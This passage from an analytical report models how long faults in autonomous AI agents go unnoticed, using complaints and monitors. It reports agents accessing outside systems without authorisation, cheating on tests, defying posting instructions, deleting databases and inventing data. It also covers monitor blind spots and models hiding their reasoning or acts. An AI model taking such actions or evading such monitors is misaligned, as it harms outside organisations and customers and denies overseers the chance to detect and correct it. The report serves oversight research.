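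A negative result from such a search can be hard to interpret. At the inquiry on 6 October, Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said of unauthorised access to Australian government systems, "We haven't found anything like this, and we have looked." He may well be right, but the company had also looked in July and missed the January case, which was already in its files.

### Outsiders who could not complain

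Lemkin and Crane noticed their losses quickly because data they needed had disappeared, and both knew which agent they had been using. The organisations in these cases had not been using the agents involved, and most had lost nothing they would miss. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected the activity. Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. Police in Philadelphia received the evidence directly, but it looked like any other worthless tip.

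Even an outsider who notices an agent's activity may not recognise that an agent is behind it. Fortune (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents used a wiki as a message board to exchange tips about cheating in the tests OpenAI was giving them. The wiki's owner could easily have mistaken these messages for spam. OpenAI describes another case, in which staff had told a model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The model also found a public benchmark's instructions to submit results on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and followed those. The people who ran the benchmark might have taken the submission for an ordinary contribution from a stranger.

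Hugging Face had the expertise to guess that a frontier lab was involved, but its guess did not identify which one. A police department or statistics office would do worse, since it would have no contract with the developer and no transcript or request ID to quote. A complaint to the wrong company would probably go nowhere, and a customer with three suppliers might have the same problem.

Outside researchers can sometimes trace agents to their developer. Transluce, a specialist lab, found links between OpenAI and groups of agents that had probed the Australian health institute and two American websites in May and June. OpenAI said that much of this activity overlapped with cases in its own review. Most outsiders lack that expertise and will depend on the developer to tell them. By October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

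Australia is considering a rule that would make developers report such incidents, and both companies told the inquiry they would welcome one. A legal deadline might have removed most of the 29 days OpenAI took to write to Services Australia, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before that, because a duty to report begins only when the developer knows of the incident.

### Monitors that act while the agent runs

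Both companies have since tightened their monitoring. Anthropic built a classifier that monitors evaluations as they run. If a model aggressively tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. The company added a similar classifier to its higher-risk training environments, adjusted to keep models from learning to evade it, and extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its strongest agents. According to Fortune, OpenAI now monitors its agents' written reasoning, tool use and actions more closely. Its earlier monitoring had not raised the alarm, so the change will help only if warnings now reach someone who can stop the run.

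In Anthropic's retrospective tests, the new live monitors reliably caught the kind of behaviour seen in the break-ins. Separate monitors, which read the model's reasoning after a run, missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5. The model had written repeatedly that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this and concluded that nobody was being harmed. Even with the whole transcript available, the monitor made much the same mistake as a customer who believes an agent's report of success.

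A live monitor can cut the time to discovery from months to seconds, but only for the behaviour it is designed to detect. A classifier for escapes and unexpected internet access would probably not have stopped the Philadelphia tip, since Claude was using a website it had permission to visit. Anthropic took a blunter approach to the October cases and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. A company can do that for a while in its own tests, but a customer who uses an agent to process orders or answer mail cannot disconnect it from the systems it works on.

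Anthropic also asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to monitor each run continuously and to end it if the model exceeds the limits of the exercise. This guidance does not apply to customers using the released models, which have their own safeguards. For example, classifiers in Claude Code's auto mode block dangerous actions when the agent is working on its own. Anthropic found that these classifiers would have stopped two of the three incidents it reported in July.

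## Does more autonomy lengthen the time before failures are noticed?

In Claude Code's auto mode, classifiers check each command before it runs and decide whether to allow it, which users used to do themselves. When agents work longer without stopping and other programs check their actions, people have fewer chances to see something go wrong. That could delay the first step of the detection window, when the customer notices the failure.

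A developer at the online shop who had to approve every command could have seen the login fail and refused to let the agent try another credential. A developer who starts the same job in the evening and reads the summary the next morning learns only that the test orders are gone. If a second agent condenses ten such summaries into one, the failed login is unlikely to appear anywhere a person will read.

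### Longer runs, fewer interruptions

In its February 2026 study of agents' autonomy, Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The longest 0.1% of these stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January. The growth was steady across model releases, so users' habits probably contributed to it. Anthropic's own staff stepped in 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20% of the time, and those with around 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time.

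Other figures in the study weaken the argument. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, and the longest turns got somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic's staff may have stepped in less because there was less to correct. Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same months. Experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newcomers. The experienced users seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble.

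Human oversight was less common on harder tasks. On Anthropic's API, people had some part in 87% of the actions in the simplest tasks and 67% in the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes labeled them as involving a person when none was involved.

Later data are mostly consistent with this. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026. Each prompt led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. The share of sessions spent operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, rose from 14% to 21% in seven months. This is the work closest to live databases. The study excludes non-interactive use, in which nobody is at the keyboard, although that is a substantial share of activity.

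OpenAI's agents are also finishing more work alone. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimates from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 46% without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents also monitor training runs, with an estimated success rate of 79%, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). But more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded over a six-month period had needed somebody to step in at least once, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*.

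A person who runs several agents at once has less attention for each. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that 28.6% of the OpenAI staff who used Codex ran five or more agents at once at some point during one week in June. The heaviest 1% of users there ran about 71 hours of agent work a day, far more than anyone could read. Outside OpenAI, about two thirds of users never ran two agents at once. But the share of individual users who asked for at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

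Review can also become less frequent. At a conference in November, OpenAI's Brian Yang described how Codex agents built ChatGPT's advertising product without any human-written code and with changes reviewed in batches, according to InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026). The team also used several layers of tests, which can replace much of the work of reading code. Other professions have no such tests. OpenAI's *How enterprises put AI to work* reports that weekly business users of Codex have grown 108-fold in legal work and fivefold in engineering since February, though the legal figure presumably started from very few users. If an agent drops a clause from a contract, no test fails, and the omission may be noticed only in a dispute years later.

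### How long until a usable complaint?

None of these studies measured how long failures went unnoticed. A simple model can show which changes would matter most.

Suppose that customers run *N* sessions a day and that a fault does harm in a share *p* of them. The customer notices a given harm with probability *v*, *D* days after it happened, and reports it with probability *r*. The maker recognises the report as a fault of the agent with probability *a*. Then *N p* harms happen each day, and *N p v r a* of them eventually lead to a complaint that the maker can use. If harms occur independently and at a steady rate, the expected wait for the first usable complaint is

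*D* + 1/(*N p v r a*) days

The first term is the delay before the customer notices a harm that will pass all three steps. The second is the average time until such a harm occurs.

The two cases below use illustrative values, not estimates. In both, customers run 1,000,000 sessions a day and the fault occurs in one session in 100,000, causing ten harms a day.

Suppose an agent empties the live databases of 10 customers a day. Every customer notices at once (*v* = 1, *D* = 0), but only one in 20 reports it (*r* = 0.05), because the rest restore a backup and get on with their work. The maker recognises half of the reports (*a* = 0.5), so it receives 10 × 1 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.25 usable complaints a day. The expected wait for a usable complaint is therefore 4 days, during which about 40 customers are harmed.

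**A silent fault.** The agent switches off a check to get a clean result. One customer in ten notices, after 30 days (*v* = 0.1, *D* = 30). The share of those customers who report it is unchanged, but the maker recognises one report in five (*a* = 0.2), because by then the transcript may be gone and the cause is harder to find. At 0.01 usable complaints a day, the expected wait is 30 + 100 = 130 days, during which about 1,300 harms occur.

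These are averages, and actual waits will vary because the first usable complaint arrives at a random time. In the loud case, the wait would exceed 12 days about one time in 20.

More autonomy would mainly lower *v* and raise *D*. If the loud deletion happens during an overnight run and the customer finds it half a day later, the wait grows from 4 days to 4.5. If longer runs halve the chance that anyone notices the silent fault, the wait grows from 130 days to 230, and the number of harms grows from 1,300 to 2,300. So the argument that autonomy lengthens the wait is weak for deletions like those at Replit and PocketOS, but much stronger for damage that customers already tend to miss.

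For loud failures, how the maker handles reports can matter more than autonomy. In the model, the maker acts after one good complaint, but in August 2025 Anthropic received complaints for about three weeks before it began to investigate. If 10 customers a day suffer the same deletion and 5% of them report it, a maker that acts only after ten reports has an expected wait of 10/(10 × 0.05) = 20 days, during which 200 customers are harmed.

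### Why wider use does not reduce the harm

Multiplying the wait by the number of harms a day gives the expected harm before the first usable complaint:

*N p D* + 1/(*v r a*)

The second term contains neither *N* nor *p*. In the loud case, it is 1/(0.05 × 0.5) = 40 however many customers there are, because adding customers speeds up complaints and harms in the same proportion.

Johnston and colleagues report that Codex's weekly users increased more than fivefold between January and June 2026. Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at API prices, has recently doubled about every month. The table shows how the two cases would change if sessions rose fivefold, or if the maker instead made the fault ten times rarer.

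| Case | Expected wait | Harms before the first usable complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Loud deletion | 4 days | 40 |
| Loud, five times the sessions | 0.8 days | 40 |
| Loud, fault ten times rarer | 40 days | 40 |
| Silent fault | 130 days | 1,300 |
| Silent, five times the sessions | 50 days | 2,500 |
| Silent, fault ten times rarer | 1,030 days | 1,030 |

For the silent fault, wider use shortens the time before it is noticed but nearly doubles the harm, because the fault now affects 50 customers a day during the 30 days before the first of them could notice.

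Improving the agent is still worthwhile, even though the rows for rarer faults show longer delays. Forty deletions in 40 days are better than forty in four, and fewer customers suffer while the maker prepares a repair. In the shop's case, the repair took six days after the maker had recognised the fault, so there would be 60 more harms at ten a day and six at one a day. But as agents get more reliable, each remaining fault will take longer to show up in complaints, so a maker can't conclude much from several weeks without a report of a deletion.

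Small product makers would wait longest. One with 10,000 sessions a day instead of a million would wait 400 days for a usable complaint about the loud deletion. The model developer has far more sessions from which a complaint could come, because its model runs in many products. But customers, if they complain at all, tend to write to the company whose product they use, as Lemkin did.

### How much did people catch when they were looking?

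People may often miss failures even when they look, which would weaken the argument that autonomy lengthens the time before failures are noticed. For a coding study described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, so a human approver working alongside it would have added very little.

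The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as they went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% once they had seen 50 or more prompts. They were working in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, and someone guarding a company's live database would presumably be more careful. But real users approve 97% of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. Most of the approved commands are harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Together with the experiment, though, it suggests that users who give up these prompts lose less oversight than the number of prompts implies.

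People seem to look harder at larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of single commands. An agent that stops twice a day with a plan might therefore get more real scrutiny than one that stops 200 times with a command. An agent can also create chances for review by stopping to ask questions. Anthropic found in its February study that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. This helps only when the model treats something as uncertain. The PocketOS agent didn't ask before a deletion because it guessed that only staging would be affected.

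Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans in August 2026. One action it is meant to block, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, is an agent searching settings files for other credentials after a login error, which is close to what happened at PocketOS and in the shop. The version Anthropic described missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, auto mode's classifier detected the danger but treated a loosely related instruction from the user as consent.

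Evidence from real use agrees with the experiment. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Of those run with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of those run in auto mode. The gap may not be entirely due to the classifier, because users had mostly chosen their own mode and the sample excluded unflagged sessions.

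This is good evidence that more autonomy need not lead to more damage, but weaker evidence about how soon the maker learns of the damage that still occurs. Blocking a command protects the customer, but Anthropic's engineers can study the attempt only if they are allowed to read the session. The flagged sessions all came from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A customer that monitors its own agents helps other customers only if it reports what it finds to the maker.

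### Adding a monitor to the model

An automated monitor does not depend on a customer noticing or complaining. If a monitor covers half of the traffic and flags half of the harms in that traffic, then at 10 harms a day it flags 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5 a day. The first true flag arrives after 0.4 days on average, or about ten hours, by which time four harms have occurred. This result does not depend on *v* or *D*, so it is the same for the loud deletion and the silent fault. For the silent fault, the number of harms before detection falls from 1,300 to four.

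This assumes that the monitor catches half the occurrences of every kind of fault. It might instead catch every occurrence of half the kinds and none of the others. It would then take about five hours to find a silent fault of a kind it can detect, but complaints would still take 130 days to reveal one of any other kind. The average would be about 65 days. Real monitors are probably closer to this second case, since the developers were slow to find faults in their own complete records.

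False alarms are the other difficulty. Anthropic reported that the early version of auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. If a monitor wrongly flagged the same share of the 500,000 sessions it covers each day, it would raise 2,000 false alarms a day alongside the 2.5 true ones. The real number could be higher, because a session contains many actions. A team that checked 100 randomly chosen flags a day would find a true one every eight days on average.

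| Fault | Complaints alone | Monitor alone, every flag checked at once | Monitor alone, 100 flags checked a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loud deletion | 4 days, 40 harms | 0.4 days, 4 harms | 8 days, 80 harms |
| Silent fault | 130 days, 1,300 harms | 0.4 days, 4 harms | 8 days, 80 harms |

A maker whose monitor raises more flags than it can check will therefore learn of an obvious deletion later than it would from complaints, but will still learn of a hidden fault much sooner. It could find failures faster by checking the most serious flags first, or by grouping similar flags, than by picking flags at random.

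The wait is also eight days if the flags go to the customers, as under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and the customers correctly identify the true ones but pass on only one in 20. A short form that raised that share to one in five would cut the wait to two days. For silent faults, persuading customers to forward what a monitor has found could achieve more than encouraging them to complain, since most of them haven't noticed the fault.

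### Models that are becoming harder to monitor

How much a monitor catches depends partly on the model being monitored. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests frontier models before release, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. AISI also warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

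In May 2026, AISI set out how oversight might get worse in a report based on 25 expert interviews, summarised in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*. By December it had test results, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) treats this as a problem both for stopping agents during use and for finding out afterwards what happened.

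OpenAI's researchers expect the same trend in one common method, reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied two abilities that make this reasoning less useful to a monitor: solving a problem without writing the reasoning down, and controlling what the written reasoning contains. Models that predict text better after their initial training tend to be better at solving problems without written reasoning. Later training by trial and reward, and training on text that other models wrote, can strengthen a model's control over what it writes. The researchers call both abilities imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

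Neither group measured detection windows in customers' systems. Some monitors would also work almost as well if written reasoning became useless. Auto mode's classifier ignores the agent's reasoning and judges each action from the user's messages and the agent's commands, so that the agent's arguments cannot lead it to a bad decision. But a maker investigating a complaint would lose one of the better clues to why the agent acted as it did, which would lower *a*.

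If the monitor's catch rate in the model fell from 50% to 10%, with the same coverage and false alarms, failures would take longer to notice. If reviewers checked every flag immediately, the wait would grow from 0.4 days to 2, which a maker could tolerate. If they could check only 100 flags a day, it would grow from 8 days to 40, and 400 harms would occur in that time. A weaker monitor therefore does the most damage when reviewers are already overloaded.

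### Which failures a complaint can correct

A complaint works best when the customer can notice the harm, somebody can undo it, and the person harmed can speak up. The Replit and PocketOS deletions met all three conditions. In other cases, the customer may notice the harm but not connect it to the agent, especially if the agent reported success.

A complaint arrives after the damage, so it can lead to a repair that protects the next customer but can't help the one who complained if the harm is permanent. In its February study, Anthropic classed 0.8% of agents' actions on its API as apparently irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, or about 8,000 actions in a sample of nearly a million. Users probably wanted most of these actions, but for the rest, only a check before the action could have helped.

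The person harmed is often not the customer. Suppose the online shop also uses an agent to handle refunds, and the agent wrongly closes a buyer's request. The buyer doesn't know that an agent was involved, let alone which company made it, and complains to the shop. The shop pays the refund and may blame a member of staff for the mistake. In the model, *v* is high here because the buyer certainly notices, but *r* is close to zero for the company that could correct the agent. Agents with more autonomy will probably cause more harms of this kind as their use spreads from coding to work that affects people outside the customer's business.

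If an agent concealed its acts, complaints would reveal almost none of its failures. Suppose an agent empties the wrong table and then fills it with invented rows, so that the next batch job runs without an error. Lemkin's agent had already produced invented data, though nobody has shown that it meant to hide anything. If *v* is one in 1,000 and the other values are the same as in the silent case, the expected wait for a usable complaint is more than 27 years. Any complaint would probably be about odd figures in a report, long after the backups had expired, and the maker would have little reason to suspect a deletion.

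Monitoring could still catch such an agent, as METR thinks it could have caught the incidents on its list. But someone has to apply it, and the agent's actions have to show that something is wrong. The trends AISI reports make it less safe to assume that they will.

Relying on complaints could also make the problem harder to see over time. A maker that corrects only what customers report will remove the faults they notice and leave the others. After several versions, complaints would fall sharply, just as they would if the agent had become safe. Reading random sessions would not easily distinguish the two cases. At one harm in 100,000 sessions, a team reading 1,000 sessions a day would see the fault about once in 100 days, assuming it recognised it. Experiments that recreate a dangerous situation, like the rebuilt incidents of Wang and colleagues, are more likely to expose a rare fault, though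 an agent that hides its acts might also behave well if it recognises the experiment.
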